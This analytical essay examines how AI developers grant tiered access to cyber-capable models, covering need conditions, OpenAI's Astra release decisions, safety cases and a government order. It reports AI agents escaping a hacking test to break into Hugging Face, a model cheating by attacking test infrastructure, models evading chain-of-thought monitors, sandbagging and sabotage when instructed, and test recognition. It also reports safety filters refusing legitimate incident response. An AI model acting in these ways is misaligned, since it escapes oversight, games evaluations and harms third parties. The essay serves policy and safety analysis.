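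Safeguards on a hosted model also lose their value once an equally capable model is free to download. Haigh expected abilities like Astra's to appear in open-weight models during 2027. Some security researchers already complain that Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

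## What counts as a concrete need

A need condition is only as strict as its definition of need. If wanting the reserve tier counts as needing it, everyone qualifies. If users must first prove that nothing else could possibly work, help may arrive after the damage. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI defines need in its access rules, but four questions separate a concrete need from a looser wish for access:

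1. Is there a named task or threat?
2. Does the general tier fail at it?
3. Does the user have the authority to do it?
4. Can the developer limit access to that task and end it afterwards?

A specific task that the general tier fails at is a need in the everyday sense. But a thief may have such a need too, so a developer also has to ask about authority and limits before it opens the more capable tier to a particular user.

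### How far the companies ask these questions

A task counts as named here if an outsider could tell when the user has finished it. Finding out which passwords an intruder stole qualifies, but "improving our security" does not. Anthropic asks applicants to describe their team's work and how they will use Claude, and OpenAI asks which defensive workflows they want to support. Most answers will describe ongoing work rather than a task that can be finished. A penetration-testing firm, for example, always has another client.

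A user whose model refuses a task needs the same model with fewer safeguards, while a user whose model isn't good enough at the task needs a stronger one. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the page that sets out the company's access rules, comes closest to requiring applicants to report such failures. Its top level, Specialized Access, is for teams that test systems such as power grids and the networks that move money between banks. Applicants must list the activities they cannot carry out at the level below, Red Team Access, and running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify. OpenAI's rules do not require applicants to show that a lower level has not met their needs.

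Both companies are strictest about authority to test a system. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that users own, operate or have explicit permission to test, and warns that buying its products does not guarantee access. Anthropic requires an organisation's own red team (staff who attack its systems to test them) to confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance.

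The rules limit access but do not end it when the task ends. Anthropic allows up to 75 users per organisation at the Red Team level and 25 at the Specialized level, and may withdraw access if it sees violations of its policies. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, so approved users of its coding app have to switch it on. But a company that got access to investigate one break-in could keep it for years if it followed the rules.

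The four questions exclude several common reasons for opening a tier, including demand and curiosity about a new model. Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access are running late because so many organisations have applied, but the number of applicants doesn't show how many have a task that weaker models can't do. Curiosity may justify a research programme, but someone who is only curious has no task to finish.

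A rival's release is not a need either. When GPT-5.5 went on general sale in April 2026, it gave no defender a new task, and some may have needed Mythos Preview less because they could now buy similar help. If the rival's model also helps attackers, there may be a need, but it comes from the attacks. A general hope of benefit is the hardest reason to exclude because it is often sincere. One factor OpenAI weighs is an applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". An excellent security team could meet that standard without having a problem that the general tier can't solve.

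### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of defenders who needed a less restricted model and did not have one. The intruders were AI agents that had escaped from an OpenAI test of hacking ability and were looking for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet on 10 July and ran their own commands on the company's servers on 11 July. By 12 July they had administrator-level control in several clusters (groups of linked servers).

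Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and that its staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. To work out what the intruder had done, they also had to reconstruct a timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

They first gave this work to commercial frontier models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, so they blocked it. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work".

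Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and did in hours what would usually have taken days. A later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), adds that open-weight models deciphered most of the commands the agent had encrypted. Hugging Face had already begun to contain and reconstruct the attack when OpenAI made contact (OpenAI, 2026).

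Hugging Face's need counts as concrete on all four questions. The task had a clear end, the models on general sale refused much of it, the company was investigating its own systems, and a developer could have given access to only a few named staff for a few days. But the blocked models were probably capable enough, since a cheaper open-weight model did the work. The responders needed a model that would accept attack data, and they had no evident use for one that wrote better exploits. A configuration with fewer filters would have been enough, so the case gives little support for opening a tier as powerful as Mythos.

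Less than a month later, OpenAI introduced Daybreak Blue, which removes the outer filters for approved defenders. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said it "fixes the gap" that had left Hugging Face's responders without frontier models. OpenAI listed incident response among Blue's uses, but Blue helps only organisations that OpenAI has already approved, and it could not have changed the refusals of Anthropic's models. By the end of November, OpenAI was also applying its standard safeguards to its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, even for Blue users, who had to choose an older model such as GPT-6 Sol to get fewer refusals. OpenAI says it is working to reduce refusals on Astra for Blue users.

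People drew different lessons from the refusals. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's co-founder, wrote that defenders everywhere needed stronger models "without restrictions", according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. Hugging Face was more cautious in its own disclosure, writing that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told CNA that developers should allocate capabilities in a controlled way instead of refusing everyone alike. Kothari's proposal fits the facts better than Delangue's, because the filters that blocked Hugging Face would also have blocked an attacker who sent the same material, and developers lacked a way to tell the two apart in time.

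### Hours against days

The main difficulty for any need condition is time. Over a weekend, the agents went from running their first commands on Hugging Face's servers to controlling several clusters within about a day. In July, Anthropic aimed to answer applications to its verification programme within two business days. Even if Anthropic had met that target, Hugging Face would have waited longer for permission than its staff spent on their analysis with GLM-5.2.

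Decisions did not get reliably faster afterwards. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gave a target of seven business days. By December the target was two days for the lowest level and two weeks for Red Team Access, though Red Team Access reviews were taking longer than that. Specialized Access had no target. Customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud wait about five more business days for Mythos. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes an application form, a check of the business by an outside firm and a decision on eligibility, with no promised time for any of them. Neither company's instructions include an emergency route.

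Vetting can be much quicker. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked one morning and Anthropic approved within three hours. The newsletter suggests that the reason was the researcher's public work tied to a specific organisation, such as published research and conference talks. One case is weak evidence, and a water utility's staff rarely have published research. Still, the case suggests that much of the delay comes from establishing who someone is, which a developer could do before anything goes wrong.

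Once OpenAI has approved an organisation, its administrators can switch on Daybreak for a team or project, and the change takes effect within about 15 minutes. A developer could therefore verify hospitals and utilities in advance, keep their access off, and turn it on for each one when it reports an incident. Some hospitals use a similar method for patient records. In an emergency, a doctor can override the usual limits on who may read a file, and the system logs the override for later review.

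An emergency route would also attract attackers, who have already tricked models by posing as defenders. An intruder who controls a company's accounts could report an emergency, perhaps a real one that they had caused. The developer could ask for confirmation by telephone or with a hardware key, and could allow only what responders usually need, such as analysis of malicious code, while still blocking requests for new exploits. These checks would slow the emergency route, but they could still take minutes instead of days.

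Rob T. Lee, who helped write a post-mortem of the break-in, doubts that responders should depend on such a route. "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is," he wrote for SANS. Hugging Face likewise advises defenders to prepare before an incident by vetting a capable model they can run themselves. Running their own model also keeps stolen passwords and customer data inside the company, which even instant access to a hosted model would not do. But maintaining one takes money and skilled staff, and many of the organisations most exposed to attack have little of either.

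### Three harder cases

A small hospital with no security team may face a concrete threat, such as a flaw in its patient-record software that criminals are already exploiting. It has authority over its own network, though perhaps not over equipment that a supplier maintains. But nobody there could direct the model or judge its answers, and the security requirements would be a burden. Even for its lowest level, Anthropic requires extra sign-in checks and digital access keys that the organisation replaces at least every seven days.

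The hospital's need is real, but giving it access would not meet that need. A security firm that already has access could do the work, and OpenAI includes incident response among the services its partners can offer. Anthropic approves similar arrangements, provided the firm's staff review everything the client receives and the client never sees the model's raw output. The questions about authority and limits then apply to the firm, which can be vetted long before the hospital calls.

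The remaining obstacle is money. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that critical services have long lacked the budget, staff and time for cyber defence. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical help (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). But OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns applicants that expressing interest guarantees neither access nor "a particular timeline", so a hospital under attack could not count on this help.

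A biology laboratory is a harder case because the biology filters are so broad. Suppose a gene therapy team wants to predict which changes to a virus's outer shell will still let the virus assemble. Fable 5 would probably pass the request to Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 or a specialised protein model can do the job, the team is inconvenienced but does not need the reserve tier. The team can check by running the problem on both. If both fail, the need is genuine. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme will not help, because it leaves the biology safeguards on at every level.

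Authority is less clear in biology than in cybersecurity. The owner of a computer network can permit an attack on it, but nobody owns a virus in that way. A university's biosafety committee can approve an experiment, but such committees usually review laboratory work, not the questions staff ask a model. Access is also harder to end, because the team keeps any design it has already obtained even if the developer closes its account. If the filter blocks routine work, such as the analysis of ordinary blood tests, thousands of laboratories have the same problem. Narrowing the filter for everyone is then better than vetting each laboratory, which would only work around a mistake in the general tier.

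Finally, an engineer at a water company might fear that attackers will soon have tools as good as the best defensive ones. OpenAI predicted the same in August, writing that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, would soon match the abilities its agents had shown. She can't act on a fear this general, which any organisation with a computer could share. She can make it concrete by naming the controller that runs her pumps and asking whether an attacker could exploit a known flaw in it from outside.

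Part of that work needs no special access, because Anthropic's general models can review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts. If the engineer has to build a working exploit to learn whether the controller is at risk, the general tier will probably block that step, and she has a concrete need for the reserved tier for that step only.

### Antibiotics held in reserve

The World Health Organization sorts antibiotics into three groups, called Access, Watch and Reserve, and states in advance when the Reserve drugs should be used. They are a last resort for infections that doctors know or suspect to be resistant to several other drugs, when the alternatives have failed or are unsuitable. These conditions resemble the first two questions, since there must be a particular infection and the usual drugs must be inadequate for it. Suspicion is enough, so a doctor with a dying patient need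 not wait for laboratory results. The WHO restricts these drugs but still wants them available where patients may need them. Bacteria develop resistance as people use an antibiotic, so even honest use can make it less effective for later patients. By contrast, a model does not become less effective with use, and the main fear is that someone will deliberately use it to do harm. A doctor can also examine the patient, while a developer often sees only text from a stranger. The WHO's example therefore supports writing down the conditions in advance, but it does not show that a developer should ration harmless uses.

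### The objection from preparation

Defenders have to prepare before an attack, so a developer that waits for a concrete need may open the tier too late. Repairs are slow, and by November maintainers had patched only about 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A hospital that gets a powerful model on the day of an attack cannot finish months of repairs in time, and staff who have never used the model will make mistakes.

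OpenAI similarly argues that defenders have a narrowing window to use AI to close gaps before attackers find them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services*, more than 100 technology and security companies, including OpenAI, signed an open letter on 27 August urging AI developers to give defenders responsible access, especially those who run critical infrastructure. Some signatories sell AI or security services and would gain from wider access, but the point about repair times holds regardless.

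A foreseeable threat is itself a need. Either a task or a threat can answer the first question, and the attack need not have begun. A water company that knows its pump controllers have an exploitable flaw needs to fix them now. Rehearsal can also count. If a hospital's security contractor will have only hours to analyse an attack, practising with the model beforehand is a task with a clear purpose and an end.

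This reply answers the objection, but it can also make the need condition meaningless. Better attack tools are a foreseeable threat to everyone, so if a foreseeable threat is enough, everyone with an honest job in security meets the condition. To prevent this, applicants must state which system is at risk, what an attacker could do to it, what the general tier has failed to do about it, and when the work must be finished. An expiry date on access would also help. If the threat persists, the user can apply again with what they learned during the first period.

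Some good preparation would still not meet the condition. The maintainers of OpenBSD did not know about their 27-year-old flaw, so they could not have named it in an application. Broad searches by a powerful model find dangers that nobody had reason to suspect, which is the best argument for a programme like Project Glasswing. A need condition can allow for this by accepting a search of one important program as a task. But the case for such a search depends on how much harm a hidden flaw could do, which brings back some of the general hope of benefit that the condition was meant to exclude.

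### Whether any developer has a need condition

A true need condition would be a rule, published in advance, that opens the tier for a particular task or event and closes it when that task or event ends. No developer appears to have published one. Anthropic's Specialized Access comes closest, since applicants must show both their authority and what the lower level prevents them from doing, but approval covers a continuing line of work rather than a single task. According to Anthropic, existing members of Project Glasswing moved into this level without fresh approval for the current models, so the members who had used Mythos longest did not have to pass the new test.

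The closest example of an event leading to access is OpenAI's response to attacks on American water systems. OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, Daybreak access and technical help, SecurityBrief Asia reports. Teams used the support to examine code and settings, develop patches and confirm the repairs while the systems kept running. The offer addressed a named threat and went to a defined group of users. However, OpenAI made it after the attacks, and no published rule entitles the next utility attacked to the same support.

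Security practitioners have not filled the gap either. A post for SANS after the Hugging Face break-in acknowledged not having "the admission criteria figured out". For defenders outside the trusted-access programmes, "which is almost everyone", it suggested starting by running a capable model on their own infrastructure.

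## How developers decide to open a tier

Developers in 2026 had no published need condition to apply, so they based the decision to open a tier mainly on readiness. The developer measures what a model can do, compares the result with a threshold, strengthens its safeguards and tests them. It then opens the tier to a few users, and later widens or tightens access. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case because the company published something at nearly every step.

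### The Critical threshold

OpenAI's thresholds come from its Preparedness Framework, a policy it first published in December 2023. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. The next level is Critical, which OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines in full. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

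- It can find zero-days of every severity, and build working exploits for them, in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against well-protected targets.

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model rated High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model rated Critical also needs adequate safeguards during development, so the rating restricts OpenAI's own researchers even if the company never plans to release the model.

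At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

### What OpenAI paused

After several days of tests, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it announced this the next day. OpenAI had not yet shown that Astra was that capable, but a developer that waits for proof may spend weeks running a dangerous model under weak controls.

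OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security rules, which included isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring Astra wherever the model acted as an agent, including in training and evaluation. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, this may have been the first time a leading AI company committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber concerns.

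OpenAI had begun other pauses earlier, after the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra played no part. It stopped certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Some large runs meant for future versions of Astra were held back for longer. These runs used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

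Astra went on general release 27 days after the August statement. OpenAI had not announced a release date beforehand, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that time was delay.

### Measuring what Astra could do

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, whose browser flaws are all public, but OpenAI suspected that the model had partly memorized the answers. In one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a published flaw from the following year, and exploited that instead.

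OpenAI built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra managed to run its own code in 31.5% of cases, and found and used two zero-days in the process.

Company experts also tested Astra on real software. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. It could use up to 64 subagents, copies that take on parts of a task. After 29 hours it broke out of a well-protected browser, though the experts later found that this build lacked some of the protections in the commercial version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the commercial version. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

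Irregular, an outside security laboratory, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

The Critical rating was therefore open to dispute. The first condition requires success against "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI described only one browser and one operating system in detail. A company that wanted to avoid the rating could have cited Irregular's results. OpenAI took the more cautious view, and Astra's later success on AISI's hardened network supports that view.

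The rating also affected safeguards and access. When OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6 Sol on 22 September, it rated the model High and kept the safeguards it had used for GPT-5.6. Approved defenders in Daybreak Blue could use GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals straight away. On the new exploit test, GPT-6 Sol had succeeded in at most 5.5% of cases.

### The evidence for readiness

OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. In the result it featured most prominently, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreak attempts (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%), while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% (53.9% to 64.1%). The intervals are far apart, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

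The selection of prompts is a likelier explanation for part of it. OpenAI generated them with attacker models that it had instructed to defeat its earlier models, so the earlier models were bound to do badly. For example, in the same kind of test, Sol refused only 5.8% of high-risk biology prompts, while Astra refused 97.3%. But Sol scored 94.3% for safety on severe biology requests in a separate test that was not built to defeat it. OpenAI took half of the jailbreak prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not merely learned its training examples. This makes Astra's score more credible, but the comparison with Sol is still unfair.

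The two models were close on more typical cyber requests. On requests drawn from real chats, Astra scored 0.970 out of 1 for safety and Sol scored 0.983. On the most realistic agent tasks, Astra scored 0.997 and Sol 0.985. Astra's advantage is mainly in resisting deliberate attempts to defeat it, which matters most for a model of this kind because a serious attacker will keep trying.

The 91.5% also applies to the model alone, so the other 8.5% of attempts would still have had to get past the classifiers. When OpenAI tested the model and safeguards together, the cyber jailbreaks it already knew about produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench. OpenAI also searched for new techniques, found some that drew out help with exploits, and took measures against them. Four private testing firms, which could see which layer had blocked each attempt, found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's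 criteria.

OpenAI also had to consider the model's own behaviour. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, and added a tempting but forbidden way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

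When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it argued that broad access would itself improve safety, because the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. That argument is harder to make for Astra, which turned flaws it had just discovered into working attacks within hours or days, so the case for releasing it depended more on the safeguards.

### The evidence against

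One of those safeguards was getting weaker. OpenAI's monitors look for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI disclosed at the launch that Astra was harder to monitor this way than Sol. Astra was less likely to write down anything incriminating and better at controlling what its reasoning contained. Among chains of thought of similar length, Astra followed instructions about how to reason 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. In one example, when it was told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer.

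When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and could sometimes commit sabotage undetected. OpenAI replied that these were adversarial tests, that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol, and that it had found no sign of Astra hiding complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. In later tests on GPT-6 Sol, monitors that could also see the model's actions caught far more sabotage than those that read only its reasoning.

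The reply is reasonable, but OpenAI's evidence that Astra behaves well comes largely from tests, which Astra often seems to recognise as tests. In the simulated coding tasks, its reasoning showed signs of this in 8.83% of cases, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

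A model that can underperform undetected also undermines the first step of the decision. OpenAI rated Astra below Critical in biology because the model missed the indicative marks on several tests. In one, on how changes to a virus's shell affect its assembly, it scored 0.528 against a mark of 0.600. There is no evidence that Astra deliberately underperformed, but a low score is less reassuring when the developer knows the model could have done so.

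Monitoring of customers' agents also has gaps. It runs alongside the agent, so harm can occur before it intervenes, and it cannot pause a conversation in some uses of the API. Most of the evidence against readiness thus concerns what Astra might do by itself. OpenAI had much better grounds for its decision as far as misuse by customers was concerned.

### What opened in September

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but did not let ordinary customers use it for advanced cyber work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), a small group of testers would get this access first. OpenAI planned to extend it afterwards through Daybreak Blue.

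OpenAI withheld a large amount of capability from ordinary customers. With ordinary access, Astra completed only 2.4% of requests for a proof of concept, an exploit that demonstrates that a flaw is real, compared with 92% with Blue access. The completion rate for red-teaming requests rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. OpenAI also reran its August completion-rate test, which consists of much more aggressive requests, and Astra with Blue access fully completed only 3.5% of them.

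These figures give a better picture of Blue than the August test did. Blue access similarly raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate for proofs of concept from 5% to 90%. With Blue access, the hospital engineer who wants to check her patient-record software would therefore have a good chance of getting a proof of concept, but probably not a complete attack that chains several exploits.

OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at first than it ultimately wanted. It warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. OpenAI accepted this friction so that it could release the rest of the model sooner.

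### GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2

On 5 November OpenAI opened a more permissive configuration to fewer people. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within limits the researcher sets. Only Daybreak Red customers could use it.

Access also widened among institutions. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO's communications agency, the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among the users of its cyber models. ENISA used the models to find four flaws, all since fixed, in software that EU institutions rely on. In a wider review of 27 software projects, which also used other companies' models, maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them. OpenAI naturally chose successes to report, but they are the kind of benefit vetted access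 should produce.

Reports disagree about how OpenAI's next release changed access to cyber capabilities. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, the date on its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reported that OpenAI was openly selling capabilities comparable to those it had restricted to vetted teams two weeks earlier, and that banks must now assume attackers have the same tools as their defenders. But the news site Infobae reported that OpenAI had tightened its cyber restrictions.

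In the system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI wrote that it had "tightened access to more permissive configurations" of GPT-6.2 Astra. At launch, it planned to offer configurations with fewer cyber refusals only to the smaller group approved for Daybreak Red.

The model on sale had become more capable, as PYMNTS said. On OpenAI's test of recent browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol reached 50.5%. Both GPT-6.2 models met the Critical threshold. But ordinary customers could use less of this ability than before. OpenAI conceded that the stricter defaults would limit some legitimate research and that the new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cyber work. Attackers would have the same tools as the banks' defenders only if the attackers got past the safeguards.

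That possibility was part of the reason for tightening. Early tests showed that both new models were easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI adjusted their refusals. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests. Mowshowitz suspects that it did badly on some biology tests because it knew they were tests. His indirect evidence is that OpenAI's own higher-level biology results hardly changed, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements.

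A developer can narrow a tier when a new model is stronger and its safeguards have not kept up, as OpenAI did with its November release. It further limited cyber access while cutting the price of general developer access to Astra by 20%.

### Anthropic's decision, April to June

In April, Anthropic withheld all of Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Nine weeks later it opened a general tier, Fable 5, which filtered out the more dangerous requests. OpenAI, by contrast, gave Astra both a general tier and a reserve tier from the start. Anthropic's approach gave more protection while its safeguards were unfinished, but ordinary customers went without all the harmless uses for two months.

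In April, Anthropic said it would not open the tier until it had developed safeguards strong enough to "reliably prevent misuse". It did not define "reliably", and no written threshold applied. In June it announced that the safeguards "are now robust enough for a general release".

Anthropic made that judgement itself. Outside testers supplied some of the evidence but had no power to approve or stop the release, and AISI was still making progress towards a universal jailbreak when Fable 5 went on sale. Anthropic had also stated its aim more precisely by then. It considered it probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

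This may be what Anthropic meant by "reliably" all along, or it may be a lower standard than the one it announced. Outsiders cannot tell, because the company gave no figure in April. If it had written, for example, that a team of experts must fail to find a universal jailbreak in two weeks, outsiders could have compared AISI's findings with that standard directly.

Anthropic also met its condition partly by blocking more. It wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards", so it made its biology filter wide. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". A developer can almost always make a general tier safe enough by removing more from it, so readiness depends on both the quality of its filters and how much it is willing to take away from honest users.

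OpenAI's process was more explicit. The company had defined the Critical level in advance, named the people who would advise and decide, and published test results on both sides. But the two companies were equally vague about the last step. OpenAI decided that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and its system card does not give a failure rate that would have stopped the release.

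### Safety cases

In November 2026 OpenAI changed how it makes these decisions. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

Unlike a list of test results, a safety case has to state what the results are supposed to prove. A safety case for Astra might have begun with the claim that general release would not add a serious risk of cyberattack. Supporting this would take at least two further claims: that customers cannot get working attacks out of the model, and that OpenAI will stop Astra if it starts an attack unprompted. The jailbreak tests support the first claim. The second relies on Astra's good behaviour in tests and on the monitors, but the evidence about test recognition and evasion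 gives reason to doubt both of these safeguards. Readers of such a safety case would quickly see that the second claim needed more work.

The review before staff use addresses the gap Anthropic left when it skipped some tests on its internal-only Model 2. OpenAI had moved towards such a review with Astra, which had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it and then went through a period of restricted use.

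The obvious weakness of safety cases is that the developer writes them. A skilled author can make a weak argument look complete by leaving out the claim that fails. Outsiders could catch this if they could read the whole case, but publishing some of the evidence would help attackers. For Astra, OpenAI published only a summary of the internal report its leaders based their decision on.

### A worked example

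Suppose a developer can express monthly benefits and expected harms in the same unit. It estimates that general release of a new model would bring a benefit of 10 and an expected harm of 25, so it waits. Better safeguards would cut the expected harm to 6, and it would then open the general tier. Giving vetted defenders access would bring a benefit of 8 and an expected harm of only 1, so they get access at once.

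| Option | Benefit | Estimated harm | Net result | Net result if true harm is five times the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release, first safeguards | 10 | 25 | −15 | −115 |
| General release, better safeguards | 10 | 6 | +4 | −20 |
| Vetted defenders only | 8 | 1 | +7 | +3 |

General release does more harm than good if the true harm is more than about 1.7 times the estimate (10 ÷ 6), while vetted access stays worthwhile until the true harm is eight times the estimate. So if the developer has underestimated harm fivefold, opening the general tier was a bad mistake, but giving defenders access was still right. This is a strong reason to begin with a few trusted users, even if the developer learns nothing from watching them.

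This matters even if the developer is not sure it has made a mistake. If p is the chance that the true harm is 30 instead of 6, the expected harm is 6 + 24p, which exceeds the benefit of 10 when p is above one in six. A developer that is 80% confident in its estimate of 6 should therefore keep the general tier closed.

A developer can withdraw a hosted model if things go badly, which works well when harm arrives steadily, as with thousands of small frauds, but badly for rare disasters. With steady harm, the developer might notice within a month, lose 20, and close the tier. For rare disasters, suppose that the harm of 6 stands for a 0.2% monthly chance of a disaster with a harm of 3,000, and the harm of 30 for a 1% chance of the same disaster. A full year without a disaster has a probability of about 98% in the first case and 89% in the second, so the developer would learn very little from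 a quiet year about which estimate was right.

The example also assumes that the two groups' benefits are separate. If the general benefit of 10 includes the 8 that defenders already receive, general release adds a benefit of only 2 against a harm of 6, and the tier should stay closed. A developer that counts the defenders' benefit twice will open the tier too early. A better trusted-access programme may therefore weaken the case for general release.

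Greater need for the tier raises the benefit of releasing it. If a wave of attacks raised the benefit of general release from 10 to 30, and the expected harm stayed at 25, the developer would have grounds to open the tier with its first safeguards. Vetting more defenders quickly would usually be better, since they bring most of that benefit at much less risk.

### The developer as its own judge

The developer estimates all of these numbers, and it has a stake in the result. It earns revenue from general release, while most of the harm from a cyberattack falls on people who never dealt with the company. A developer that counted only a third of the harm would value the first general release in the example at 10 − 8.3 = 1.7, and so would open the tier with its original safeguards. It could do this while being honest about the risks. When a decision is close, even a small bias in the estimates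 can change it.

A developer's interests do not always favour releasing a model. OpenAI gained a competitive advantage while it kept Astra to itself, as one of its executives remarked. A developer may therefore also overstate the danger of a model it would prefer to keep.

OpenAI's conduct is evidence against part of the objection. It accepted a Critical rating that it could have disputed, delayed the model, published evidence that monitoring had become harder, and made GPT-6.2 less useful to paying customers. A company that cared only about early revenue would hardly have done so. But a developer that behaves well under one set of commercial pressures may not under another. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its control over them. It reasoned that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the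 world could be less safe. That may be true, but any developer with a less careful rival could use the same reasoning to drop almost any commitment.

Irregular and AISI could measure Astra's cyber abilities without relying on OpenAI's judgement, but OpenAI alone decided whether the safeguards were sufficient. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested a version of Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still did not refuse about one in six. OpenAI has not published the standard for judging whether that is good enough.

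Vetted access needs less outside scrutiny than general release because it can tolerate much larger errors in the estimates. For general release, a developer could publish in advance the failure rate at which it would hold a model back, and let outside testers report whether the safeguards stay below that rate. The developer would still choose the standard, but could not change it after seeing the results.

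## When a government decides who gets access

In June 2026 the US government twice made part of this decision for a developer. It ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, and it asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 to only a few partners at first. Developers could still legally release most models without permission, but officials could influence their decisions in four ways.

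In a consultation, the developer asks officials for their views, then decides for itself. Anthropic planned to choose further partners for Mythos 5 this way. In testing before release, government evaluators also use the model. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Google gave the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber in July. A request goes further, because officials ask the developer to change its plans, as they did with GPT-5.6. The developer may refuse but has to consider how officials might respond. Only a legal order, like the one Anthropic received, removes the choice. OpenAI delayed Astra in August and announced this as its own decision.

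### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, it received a government directive, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The Commerce Department now required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models on sale.

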